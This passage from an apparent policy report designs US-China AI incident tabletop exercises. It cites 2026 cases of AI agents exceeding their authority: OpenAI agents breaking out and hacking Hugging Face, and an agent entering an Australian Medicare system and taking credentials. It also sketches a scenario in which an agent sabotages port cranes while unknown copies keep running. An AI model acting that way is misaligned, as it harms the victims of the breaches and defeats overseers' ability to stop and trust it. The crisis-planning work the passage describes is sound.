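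Since Washington and Beijing have already agreed to set up an AI incident channel, a purely unofficial exercise would now be too weak. A sensible order would be to test the scenario in Track 2, play it in Track 1.5 with some of the people who will run the channel, and then drill the duty officers in Track 1. The organiser may have to ask both governments who will run the channel, because as late as 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not say who would staff it.

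### Matching people across two systems

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the AI talks for Washington, and his counterpart is Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who oversees China's economic policy. China's commerce ministry said the first round, in September 2026, was part of the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times. Both men have access to their presidents, but neither one's staff would be the first to notice a runaway agent or know how to stop it.

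Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, describes an "expertise-authority gap" in which companies, universities and specialised safety groups have much of the knowledge, while governments have the power to manage a crisis. Xiao, who is at Tsinghua University, suggests starting with designated emergency contact points in the relevant agencies, which could later develop into a fuller crisis mechanism.

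The organiser should therefore match people by the job they would do in an incident, since titles can mislead:

| Job in the incident | Possible American players | Possible Chinese players |
|---|---|---|
| Advising the president | Treasury and National Security Council staff | He Lifeng's staff and the foreign ministry |
| Judging what the AI system did | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | A testing institute such as Shanghai AI Lab |
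| Protecting networks | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | The national computer emergency response team |
| Deciding whether it is an attack | Pentagon and intelligence staff | PLA and state security staff |
| Stopping the system | The developer and whoever is running the agent | The developer and whoever is running the agent |

The testing row is the hardest to match. Under the American government's AI Action Plan, its standards agency, which includes CAISI, is to work with industry on adding AI to incident response, according to Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*. Shanghai AI Lab has run its own tests for extreme risks, and a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic said its results were similar to his company's, according to Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*. But the lab is a research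 laboratory without authority over Chinese companies, so an official who has that authority would have to join its scientists.

Military players are the easiest to leave out, and the ministries seem to have left them out of the 2016 cyber exercise. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a standing dialogue whose subgroups would include technical officials, companies, and civilian and military cybersecurity staff. Each side should include at least one military officer, because someone in the military will be arguing that the stopped port cranes are an attack while the civilians are still looking for a fault.

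### Why AI companies must play themselves

In a nuclear exercise, officials can speak for the whole system because the state owns the weapon and its officers know where the missile is and whether anyone has launched it. With a frontier AI system, a private company usually holds the logs, knows what the agent's instructions were and can shut it down. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, calls AI risk management "a public problem in private hands". An official who plays the company can only guess what it would know after an hour, or what its lawyers would let it say.

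Governments may play little part in an AI incident, as a real case shows. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that in July 2026 about 700 agents belonging to the American company OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Xiao adds that an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain them. One private company lost control of its agents, another was the victim, and part of the remedy came from a third company in a rival country.

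Domestic exercises already include companies. In 2024 CISA's joint centre for working with industry ran a four-hour tabletop exercise about a cyberattack involving an AI-enabled system. SecurityWeek reports that more than 50 experts from agencies and companies met at a Microsoft site in Virginia to practise sharing information. A joint exercise needs fewer people from each company, perhaps the head of incident response, an engineer who can read the logs, and a lawyer, because an admission can lead to legal costs. State attorneys general opened investigations into OpenAI after the Hugging Face hack, according to Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

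Some Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numerical values that a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights can run a copy, so the developer may be unable to stop an agent built on its model. In that scenario, the key player is the customer or cloud company running the agent.

Inviting particular companies will be awkward. On 8 September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by collecting their output, a practice called distillation. China called the accusation groundless. The organiser could avoid this problem by inventing a company for each side and staffing it with people from several real ones, so that no firm would have to act out its own failure in front of a competitor. American companies would also need legal advice beforehand, because US export rules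 can treat a technical explanation given to a foreigner as an export.

### Interpreters, seniority and continuity

Interpreters need the scenario and an agreed glossary in advance, and permission to stop the game when a term has two meanings. "Super intelligence" is one such term. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two leaders agreed to use it instead of "artificial intelligence". The US government now uses it for all AI, but a Chinese engineer who hears a literal translation may think of a machine far beyond human ability and conclude that a faulty port agent does not qualify. Each side should bring its own interpreters, and the teams should exchange important messages in writing in both languages.

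The best players are the people who would take the call at night and the officials one or two levels above them, who could approve an answer. Very senior players tend to give speeches, and very junior ones have to ask permission for everything. A minister is more useful at the debrief, where the players can ask for a change in the rules. The organiser should also watch for a delegation that becomes more junior from one round to the next, as the Chinese delegation did in the last years of the Pacific Forum's nuclear dialogue.

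Participants in that dialogue took years to become candid with each other, so replacing everyone each year would lose most of that progress. Officials change jobs, particularly after American elections, and company engineers change employers even more often. Each side could therefore promise to bring back at least half its players and to name a deputy for each important role.

### Sorting what each side may say

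Players will freeze if every fact needs clearance, and may reveal too much if none does. Both governments should agree on three lists before play starts:

| List | Examples | Reason | Rule during play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareable | Contact points, severity, whether the system is stopped | The other side needs these facts at once, and they give away little | The duty officer sends them without asking |
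| Negotiable | Activity logs, affected network addresses | They help the victim check the story, but may expose customers or surveillance | A named official approves an extract |
| Closed | Model weights, unpublished capabilities, detection methods | They could help a rival build, steal or evade something | The team gives a standard refusal |

Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, distinguish two dangers in conversations of this kind. One is proliferation, where the rival learns how to build more capable systems that it could use for attack. The other is unintended capabilities disclosure, where the rival learns how capable a country's systems already are. This could reveal what weaknesses to target, or embolden the rival by removing its uncertainty.

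Harmless-sounding remarks can cause the second kind of leak. If an engineer mentions that a company has started testing whether its model can help with a particular weapon, listeners may infer that it can. A sudden increase in safety measures can suggest a jump in capability. Some participants may also reveal secrets on purpose, hoping to build trust. It is uncertain whether such leaks would speed up the AI race. Guest and Williams cite one formal model in which knowing more about rivals makes a race more dangerous, and a later one in which it does so only if a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning.

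Refusing to answer a question can also reveal information. If a team answers nine questions about an agent and declines the tenth, the other side will study the tenth. Each team should therefore have a security adviser who also gives the standard refusal to some harmless questions, so that a refusal reveals less. Singer recommends two firm limits that belong on the closed list. Neither side should explain how it prompts models to reveal sensitive data, or share specialised knowledge in fields such as biology that would increase the danger.

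The negotiable list will produce most of the useful play. In the port case, the injured government wants the addresses the agent used, to block them and compare them with its own records. The other government may worry that the addresses would show which foreign networks it was watching. A short extract covering only the port might satisfy both, and the exercise would show how long the officials took to agree on it.

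### Invented countries, attribution and a shared control team

Invented countries let participants describe a bad decision without accusing their own government of it. They are less suitable for an exercise about a communication channel, because an imaginary state has no real duty officer or approval process. As a compromise, the organiser can invent the countries, the company and the AI system but copy the real governments' procedures. Once both sides are used to playing, the organiser can switch to the real names.

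These exercises usually run under a non-attribution rule, often called the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not say who said it. The rule protects people from the press better than from their own colleagues, who are in the room and may write a report. Xiao wants safe venues online or in third countries, where researchers can disagree without fearing that attendance will make future travel or academic exchanges harder. Private conversations after the game also help, as they did after the North Korea exercise.

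Deniability conflicts with the four-question test, which needs documents. The organiser can reduce the conflict by recording texts without naming speakers. Dated drafts of a notification form from before and after the game would show what the exercise changed without exposing anyone.

The control team should have a co-director from each country, and either should be able to veto an inject that humiliates one side or includes a request for closed information. Both would know the whole public story, but each country's half of the control team could give its own players private details that the other half never sees, such as what the company's engineers have found. If the co-directors disagree about the result of a move, a neutral third person chosen beforehand can decide.

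### Nuclear locks and the case for helping a rival

The idea of giving a rival safety knowledge has a Cold War precedent in permissive action links, coded locks that keep a nuclear weapon from working until someone with authority supplies the code. The United States first wanted them because of its allies. According to the National Security Archive, President Kennedy and McGeorge Bundy stopped sending nuclear weapons to NATO countries until plans for the locks were under way. They feared that an ally might seize a weapon or that someone might make "a psychotic attempt to fire one".

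It was harder to decide whether to tell Moscow about the code locks on American nuclear weapons. If the Soviet Union adopted similar locks, Americans would be safer from a missile fired by a rogue Soviet officer. But if Moscow knew that American weapons needed a code, it could try to cut the communications links that carried it, and if its own arsenal were safer, it might feel free to spread its weapons more widely. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the idea of the locks in a public speech in Michigan but withheld the engineering details. He did so partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would take similar precautions. The Soviet Union later had its own locks, but it is hard to say how much the American example mattered, because Moscow also had strong reasons of its own to control its officers.

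The same distinction works for AI up to a point. A government can tell its rival that a company must be able to shut down every copy of an agent, and how often it tests this, without describing the software. But a lock is separate from the warhead, whereas many AI safety methods are part of what makes a model useful. Guest and Williams give the example of training on human feedback, which makes a model easier to steer and therefore more valuable to anyone, including a military. They think some research is safer to share, such as work on how AI systems interact with each other.

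The Center for American Progress goes further and wants both countries to publish their latest research on alignment and control, since an uncontrolled system in either one would threaten both. That may be right, but an exercise does not require it. Players need to know whether the agent has stopped and why they should believe it has, and explaining the general idea behind a safeguard is usually enough for that.

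### Objections in Washington

Critics have good reasons to distrust a joint exercise. A rival who watches a government respond to an incident learns who has to approve a decision, how long it takes to identify an attacker, and which agencies fail to talk to each other. It could time a real attack to exploit what it learned. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, a former US export control attaché in Beijing, as saying that Washington gets "visibility into where China is going" and comes to understand its vulnerabilities by talking. A Chinese security official could cite that remark as a reason not to take part.

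The two sides should rehearse their messages and leave out their response plans. Each team can discuss retaliation, network defence and intelligence in its own room, and pass only its message to the other side. The control team can replace real delays with invented ones. Some information will still get through, especially about personalities and habits, but the channel is useless unless a rival knows who answers it and how quickly.

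Deception is a more serious worry. If Beijing learns from an exercise which explanations Washington finds convincing, it also learns how to disguise an attack as a malfunction, and Washington learns the same about Beijing. No rule can remove this danger, but the organiser can reduce it by rewarding evidence that the injured side can check, such as addresses that match its own records or a shutdown it can observe. A team that learns to ask for such evidence should be harder to fool than one that has only learned to recognise a sincere tone.

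Companies worry about technology theft as much as governments do. An exercise brings together engineers from competing firms, and a few of them may be there to recruit or gather intelligence. Guest and Williams leave espionage at such meetings out of their analysis and say they would welcome work on it, so nobody should claim that the risk is negligible. Sensible precautions include a neutral venue, clean laptops, no live models and no laboratory visits. Distillation, the subject of the September accusations, works by querying a model many times, which doesn't require attending an exercise.

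The last American objection comes from people who want more cooperation. They fear that the two governments will hold an exercise, publicize it and keep racing. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two months later, he opposed global rules on AI in Shenzhen, EconoTimes reports. Kimmel notes that both governments may want to be seen talking while doing nothing. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore whom Lim and Kok interviewed, expects the notification mechanism to do little to reduce competition.

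He is probably right, and an organiser should not promise otherwise. A warning about a runaway agent is worth having even if neither country slows down, just as the 1963 hotline was worth having during an arms race. The danger is that officials will cite the exercise as a reason to refuse limits on AI development. The published summary can make this harder by listing the risks the exercise did not address.

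### Objections in Beijing

Chinese critics suspect that Washington will write the definitions, including what counts as an incident. Before the September talks, a post from China's state broadcaster, quoted by the Center for American Progress, set two conditions: the talks should distinguish a "genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition", and the United States should first prove that its rules bind its own companies. These critics would see an American scenario in which a Chinese open-weight model goes wrong as propaganda for restricting Chinese models, especially if the American definition of an incident left out AI-assisted hacking by US agencies.

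The Center for American Progress replies that Washington has already restricted releases by Anthropic and OpenAI, while exempting Chinese open-weight models from its framework. That addresses part of the second condition, but the framework is secret, so Beijing cannot check how it works. An organiser can address the first condition more directly by running the scenario twice with the same definition, changing the faulty agent's country of origin the second time. The two sides should write out what each important term covers. Xi has called for AI that is "secure and controllable", and Kimmel warns that such words can mean protecting users or protecting a country's technology from foreigners.

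Chip controls are harder to exclude from a simulation. Beijing can argue that a country which denies China advanced chips has no standing to ask it for openness about safety. Singer rejects any exchange of chips for safety commitments, and Kimmel would leave export controls to the economic talks. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the September negotiators did keep chip controls out of their discussion of incident alerts. The dispute was still unresolved after the presidents met in November, according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

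The separation is fragile because the AI dialogue is part of the economic talks, and the same two men handle both. A government could cancel an exercise over an unrelated dispute about tariffs or chips. Xiao asks governments to avoid new sanctions just before a dialogue, but no organiser can guarantee that they will. The organiser can ask both sides to name working-level sponsors outside the trade teams and to agree in advance on a reserve date, so that a delegation ordered to stay away can postpone.

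## Writing the scenario: an AI agent that does harm across a border

Two incidents from 2026 can supply much of the material for a joint exercise on AI. In one, an American company's agent got into an Australian government system, and the company took almost three months to report it. In the other, American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship because an AI chatbot had misidentified its cargo.

### The Medicare breach

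In June 2026 OpenAI was testing an experimental model that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products and was not intended for release. One task was to research how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. The model had trouble finding the figures. According to OpenAI's statement, quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), the model then gained access to non-public parts of a statistics service for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It retrieved internal files and wrote files to the server, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed anyone's medical records.

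An Australian minister later tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct the delays, in Australian time:

| Date | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the Medicare service | – |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
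| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public | 29 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the service, see the email | 1 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and alerts the national cyber agency | 4 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 4 |

OpenAI accounts for 83 of these 92 days. It apparently did not know about the breach for most of the first 54. Its staff found the breach while reviewing billions of past runs after the Hugging Face attack in July. The next 29 days are harder to excuse. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), the company said it wanted to finish investigating before it sent a detailed account. OpenAI has since conceded that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

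The Australian side was slow too. Its staff checked the inbox once a day. According to a Guardian report that Bot Mutiny cites, they did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September, although the email had offered a briefing.

OpenAI also changed its account. In its first email, it said it had no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its 28 September statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that a senior executive appeared before Australian lawmakers on 6 October and that the company conceded it had botched its handling of the incident.

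Australia is an American ally, and its acting prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". Chinese players may well know the case, because Xinhua covered it in *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). They could reasonably ask why an American company that took twelve weeks to tell an ally would tell China within hours.

### The misidentified cargo

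In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. That September, CNN's Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that the report was false.

*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises how the mistake spread. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which made it look like ordinary analysis. Aircraft were in the air and armed troops were preparing to board when officials checked the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation.

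One of CNN's four anonymous sources said the report "almost started a war". This is one person's judgement. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not specify what the ship was really carrying or where it was going. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, says China's foreign ministry claimed not to know about the episode.

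The commentary also suggests that the near-miss led to the AI incident channel, since negotiators met two days after CNN's story appeared, but it acknowledges that neither government has connected the two. Two days is very little time for a news story to change a negotiating position. However, some American officials had known about the error for months, and knowing about it may have influenced them.

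In the Medicare case, an AI system did something its operators had not authorised, and in the ship case, one produced a false accusation against a country. A scenario should include both problems, because a government that suffers an AI incident may well use AI to work out who caused it.

### How an AI incident differs from older crises

A radar operator who sees a ballistic missile usually has little doubt that a state owns the launcher. The intent behind an AI agent's action is harder to judge, as with the stopped port cranes. Even in the Medicare case, the intent is slightly mixed, because OpenAI's staff chose the task but not the means.

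The question of intent comes up quickly after an incident. In the transcript of the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), a journalist asked whether a state was behind the agent, even though OpenAI had already admitted that the agent was its own. OpenAI's apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), called for better ways to disclose such behaviour, "whether malicious or unintentional". A victim's server records may look the same in both cases.

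The company may also learn of the incident before its government does, or it may hold the only useful records without realising what they mean. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. Disease outbreaks are similar up to a point, since Wuhan's hospitals knew about the new disease before Beijing did. But China's hospitals already had a legal duty to report cases to the national authorities and an online system for doing so.

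Copies of an agent can keep running after its developer has stopped the one it knows about. Huxiu reports that OpenAI's July test involved about 1,200 agents, of which about 700 got out. A company that says it has shut an agent down is therefore making a claim about every copy. It may be sincere but wrong, because nobody can check every rented server in the world.

Finally, the developer may be unable to explain what happened. A human hacker knows what the hack was for, but a developer may be able to list what an agent did without knowing why it did not give up. Even the list can be wrong at first, as the change in OpenAI's account of the credentials shows. Officials used to dealing with hackers are likely to mistake an incomplete explanation for evasion.

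They will also have trouble checking it. Huxiu contrasts AI accidents with warheads, which inspectors and satellites can count, and says outsiders learn how serious an accident was only from the party responsible. That is largely true of what happened inside the company, but the victim also has its own records.

### Choosing the incident and setting up the rooms

Ruhl (2024) describes two possible incidents in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*. In one, an autonomous American military system loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US government wants to tell the PLA that whatever it does next is unintended. In the other, an AI system at a company in a third country starts accumulating resources on stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure.

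The military case would suit an exercise between armed forces, but it leaves out private companies. Neither side is to blame in the third-country case, which would make it a good warm-up but also means that neither side has to admit anything. Ruhl also suggests that the two governments might have only minutes to act in that case. Officials who need approval for every message could not respond that quickly, however well they had rehearsed.

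The port case is a better main scenario because one side has to explain itself and has hours to do so. In this version, an American company testing an unreleased research agent over a weekend asks it for figures on shipping delays. When the agent cannot find them, it enters a non-public system at a Chinese city's port authority and changes some records. The cranes' safety controls then stop the cranes at 14:00 Beijing time on a Saturday, which in summer is 02:00 in Washington.

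Only the two co-directors and their control team know all of this. The players sit in three rooms, one for the Chinese team, one for the American government and one for the American company. The company needs its own room because its players have to decide whether to report the incident, and American officials in the same room would know about it at once. The Chinese team includes a port manager who answers to the city, the duty officer for the AI incident channel and a military cyber officer. The rooms can communicate only in writing, through the control team.

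Real approvals take too long for a half-day exercise, so the control team advances the scenario clock for each one instead. A legal review might take two hours of scenario time, and waking a senior official might take one. Players who ask for both have used three hours of the crisis, even if they spent only five minutes on the request. The delays then come mostly from the players' choices.

Before play starts, each Chinese player privately writes down how long China would wait for an explanation before retaliating. Each American player writes down a guess at the same number. The control team keeps the answers sealed until the debrief.

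### The half-day exercise

The briefing starts at 09:00 and play at 09:20. The scenario hours below are for a slow run. If the company reports sooner, the control team moves the later messages forward.

| Clock and scenario hour | Inject | Who sees it | Decision it forces | Likely errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:20, hour 0 | The cranes stop, delaying cargo that includes medicine | The port manager | Report a breakdown, report an intrusion or try to fix it quietly | Blaming old equipment to avoid trouble with the city |
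| 09:35, hour 1 | Ten automatic alerts arrive, one of which shows that a test agent reached a foreign network; an engineer stops the agent | The company | Report now or investigate first | Overlooking the alert; waiting for a complete account |
| 09:55, hour 3 | A polished report, written partly by AI, traces the intrusion to the United States and blames a US military unit | The Chinese team | Accept the report, ask for the evidence behind it or ask Washington | Treating an American server as proof of an American order |
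| 10:15, hour 4 | Chinese military cyber units go on alert for no known reason | The American government | Raise the American alert level, ask Beijing or ask American companies | Mistaking a defensive alert for preparations to attack |
| 10:35, hour 6 | The company reports that it has stopped an agent that may have affected a Chinese port, cause unknown | The American government | Send a partial warning or wait for confirmation | Promising that the danger is over |
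| 10:55, hour 8 | A second port stops; the company finds signs of a copy running on rented servers in a third country | The Chinese team learns about the port, and the company about the copy | For China, whether this is a second attack; for the company, whether to correct its report | Trying to remove the copy before admitting that it exists |
| 11:15, hour 10 | China's leaders want a recommendation within the hour; the American message has just arrived | The whole Chinese team sees the request, but only the duty officer sees the message | Retaliate, make a public accusation or wait; for the duty officer, whom to wake | Recommending retaliation while the message sits on one desk |
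| 11:40, hour 13 | The message reaches the port and the military cyber unit, followed by a correction: the agent did take credentials, which the company had denied | Everyone | For China, what evidence to ask for; for the Americans, what to release | Taking the correction as proof of lying; defending the first version |

Play ends at 12:00, which leaves an hour for the debrief. Each team sees only some of the injects, so the pace is less hectic than it looks in the table.

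Nine of the ten alerts the company receives at hour 1 should be trivial, because AI misbehaviour is common and mostly harmless. Huxiu cites a British research centre that had recorded 1,664 cases of AI systems acting out of control by 9 August 2026, 306 of them in July. If the control team sent only the important alert, the company's players would know that it mattered.

The report at hour 3 draws on the cargo-ship case and should be in a format that the Chinese players recognise and trust. The control team prepares a file of the evidence behind the report, which shows that the software named the military unit based on an old news article. The Chinese players receive the file only if they ask for it, and asking uses up an hour. In the debrief, the control team can reveal whether anyone asked.

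At hour 8 the two governments can contradict each other without anyone lying. The company told Washington at hour 6 that it had stopped the agent, which was true of the copy it knew about. If the company does not correct this before the American message goes out at hour 9, Beijing will read at hour 10 that the agent has stopped, two hours after a second port went down. The company's players may want to wait until they understand the other copy. The control team should let them make that mistake, because they will learn more from the delay than from any warning.

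If the Chinese team retaliates at hour 10, the exercise continues. The control team might announce an outage at an American port, so that the Americans have to decide whether to send their explanation anyway. The debrief can then examine which fact would have changed the decision to retaliate and who had it, so the exercise has not failed, though some players will probably feel that it has.

### Adding up the delays

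A warning helps only if the people advising on retaliation receive it in time. The figures below are illustrative because nobody has measured these delays for a real AI incident between the United States and China.

| Stage | Slow run (hours) | Faster company report (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| The cranes stop; the company detects its agent's activity | 1 | 1 |
| The company reports to the American government | 5 | 1 |
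| The American government checks the report and approves a message | 3 | 3 |
| The message crosses the channel and the Chinese duty officer opens it | 1 | 1 |
| The duty officer gets it to the port and the military cyber unit | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **13** | **9** |
| China's decision on retaliation | 10 | 10 |
| **Result** | **3 hours late** | **1 hour early** |

If the company still took five hours but Washington took one hour instead of three, the warning would arrive at hour 11, which is still too late. The same would be true if only the last stage in Beijing were cut to one hour. Both governments would have to speed up to match what the company could achieve alone.

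That result depends on the numbers, which an organiser should replace with the times the players actually took. The Medicare case partly supports making the company's stage the longest, but it is an imperfect guide. Nothing in Australia had visibly broken, so nobody at OpenAI faced a deadline. If a stopped port were in the news, a company might make the connection much sooner, though its lawyers might also become more cautious.

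The table also shows why a message's arrival time in Beijing is a poor measure of success. In the slow run, the duty officer opens the message at hour 10, just as the leaders ask for advice. The channel's log would record a delivery before the decision, even though the advisers had not seen the message.

The ten-hour limit is the least certain figure. A short early message, admitting only that an American agent may be involved, might persuade China's leaders to wait, or it might convince them that Washington had known all along. The organiser can test the limit by comparing the players' sealed estimates with what they did. If most Chinese players wrote "two days" beforehand but recommended retaliation after ten hours, something in the exercise made them less patient, and the organiser should use the debrief to find out what it was.

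### The mirrored version

On a second half-day, the two countries swap roles. A Chinese developer has published the weights of a model, and unknown people are using rented servers in the United States to run an agent built on it. The agent stops the cranes at an American port at 14:00 on a Saturday in Washington (02:00 on Sunday in Beijing). These times are illustrative too. The developer has no connection to this copy and cannot stop it. The room that held the American company now holds the Chinese developer, and a fourth room holds the American company that rents out the servers.

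| Scenario hour | Inject | Who sees it | Decision it forces | Likely errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The cranes stop | The American port operator | Tell the government or try to fix it quietly | Waiting because of possible lawsuits |
| 2 | A report written partly by AI identifies the model as Chinese and concludes that Beijing ordered an attack | The American government | Accept it, ask for the evidence or ask Beijing | Confusing the model's developer with the people running it |
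| 4 | A complaint arrives about a customer, who turns out to have used a false name | The server company | Cut the customer off, preserve the records or call the government | Deleting the records along with the agent |
| 6 | The duty officer opens an American message demanding that China stop the agent | The Chinese duty officer | Acknowledge it now or wait for instructions | Saying nothing until the leadership has decided |
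| 9 | The developer tells officials that it cannot stop the agent and does not know who is running it | The Chinese government players | Pass this on or wait for more information | Denying any Chinese connection; promising a shutdown that nobody in China can carry out |
| 10 | The president wants a recommendation within the hour | The American government | Retaliate, make a public accusation or wait | Taking "we cannot stop it" as a refusal |

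In the slow run, Washington takes five hours to send its question, and the Chinese duty officer takes another hour to open it. Officials then take three hours to find the developer and five more to approve its answer and send it back. The answer arrives at hour 14, four hours after the president asked for a recommendation. An acknowledgement sent at hour 6 would arrive in time, though it would explain nothing.

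The agent's servers are in the United States, so the fastest way to stop it is for the server company to disconnect its customer. That might take minutes once somebody asks. American players who spend the morning demanding action from Beijing may never ask the company. The Chinese developer can still help by describing how its model normally behaves and how defenders might recognise it. The players representing the developer have to decide whether to offer this help to a government that is accusing their country of an attack.

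Playing both versions also shows whether each team holds itself to the standard it applies to the other. In the first version, the Americans ask China to believe a company that cannot explain its own agent, and in the second the Chinese ask the Americans to believe a developer that cannot stop an agent built on its model. The organiser can compare how many hours each team allowed the other and what evidence each demanded. If possible, the same people should play on both days, since otherwise any difference may come from the players' personalities.

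### What the scenario borrows and what is new

Several features of the scenario come from nuclear practice. The plan for the 1961 Berlin game, which Thomas Schelling helped devise, also gave each team its own version of events. The message that stays on one desk resembles the Norwegian rocket notice that never reached Russia's defence ministry, and the unexplained alert at hour 4 resembles Moscow's misreading of Able Archer. Organisers can use these features with some confidence because they reproduce mistakes that governments have made.

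The scenario borrows two elements from cyber exercises, traffic that leads back to another country and the need to get records from a company before somebody deletes them. Unlike the players in the second American–Chinese game of 2011, who knew from the start who had attacked them, the players here spend most of the morning arguing over who is to blame.

The reluctant port manager comes from the outbreak in Wuhan rather than from any of the pandemic exercises. The second port, like a second cluster of cases, shows that the problem has spread and that the first report was incomplete.

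Other parts of the scenario had to be new. No published account of a joint exercise between the United States and either rival describes a private company with its own room and secrets, an honest assurance that becomes false because of an unknown copy, a developer that cannot stop its own model, or an AI-written report that blames the wrong party. The Green-Land role-play came closest, but its faulty weapon belonged to a state. The Institute for Security and Technology's exercise dealt with a company that might have lost control of its AI, but as far as is known it had no real Chinese team.

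These new parts are the most likely to confuse players or seem contrived. When the control team tests its injects on players from one country, it should check that engineers find the second copy believable and that officials do not guess too early that the hour 3 report is wrong.

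## Turning an exercise into a notification protocol

After the port exercise, the organiser will have a record of who waited for whom, and for how long. The two governments could use such a record now, because they have agreed to set up an AI incident channel but have published no rules for it. No exercise led to that agreement, which came first, but one could still supply the threshold for a warning, the deadlines or the wording of the first message.

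### Where the channel stood in early December 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi had AI on their agenda when they met in Beijing in May 2026, but the proposal for an incident channel became public on 20 September. After talks with Vice-Premier He Lifeng, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters in New York that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. According to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026), an Associated Press report, Xinhua mentioned only talks on issues "relating to AI".

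Trump and Xi endorsed the idea later that week. The White House published a fact sheet on 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own text the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both passages on AI, which are almost identical. Both announce a dialogue on risks and benefits and a bilateral channel for incidents. The American text schedules the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese text "in November 2026". The American text also uses the White House's term "super intelligence", while the Chinese text still uses "AI". Since the two governments published different names for the technology, they have probably not yet agreed on what counts as an incident involving it.

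On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US–China Relations that the two governments were building a direct channel, so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious incident. He also wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings, according to Sputnik's Chinese-language report. EconoTimes reported that he expected the November talks to cover checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over consequential decisions, but China's public summary listed neither subject.

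It is unclear whether the November dialogue took place. Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent afterwards reported their understanding about human involvement in military decisions, but this is not a rule about incidents. Five days later, Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an article for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, still described the dialogue as planned for that month. By early December, neither government was known to have announced a meeting or a result. Officials may have met privately or postponed the dialogue. According to Ng, the two presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

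Neither government had published answers to these questions:

- Who staffs the channel, and does anyone answer at night?
- Which incidents require a warning?
- How soon must a government send one, and with what information?
- What must the other government do when it arrives?
- Is the channel a new line, or does it run over an existing one? An article in Lawfare on AI hotlines considers both possible.

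In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that Washington or Beijing could mistake a technical event for an attack, because they have no shared criteria for when an incident warrants a notice and no common understanding of how to respond. LaRoche contrasts this with the crisis communication between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War. The 1963 hotline was of some use without such criteria, but in 1967 the leaders used it to discuss a war that both could see. A government may not recognise an AI incident as something to report, so LaRoche's argument is stronger for AI than it would have been for the hotline.

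Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes the channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other. The channel has no means of enforcement or verification, so it would work only while both governments find it useful. It also would not slow either country's AI development.

### What Beijing wants to discuss

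The most detailed public account of the Chinese agenda is *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. The post is unofficial, but its writer had spoken to people close to the Chinese negotiators. These sources said that there had been too little time in September and that the two sides planned to take up specific issues in November.

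The post sets out three subjects. The two countries would first agree on how to classify and grade AI risks, including what counts as a "major risk" and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if a government fails to report. The last subject is participation, and the post calls for China to have a full part in discussions of AI and for more countries to have a voice.

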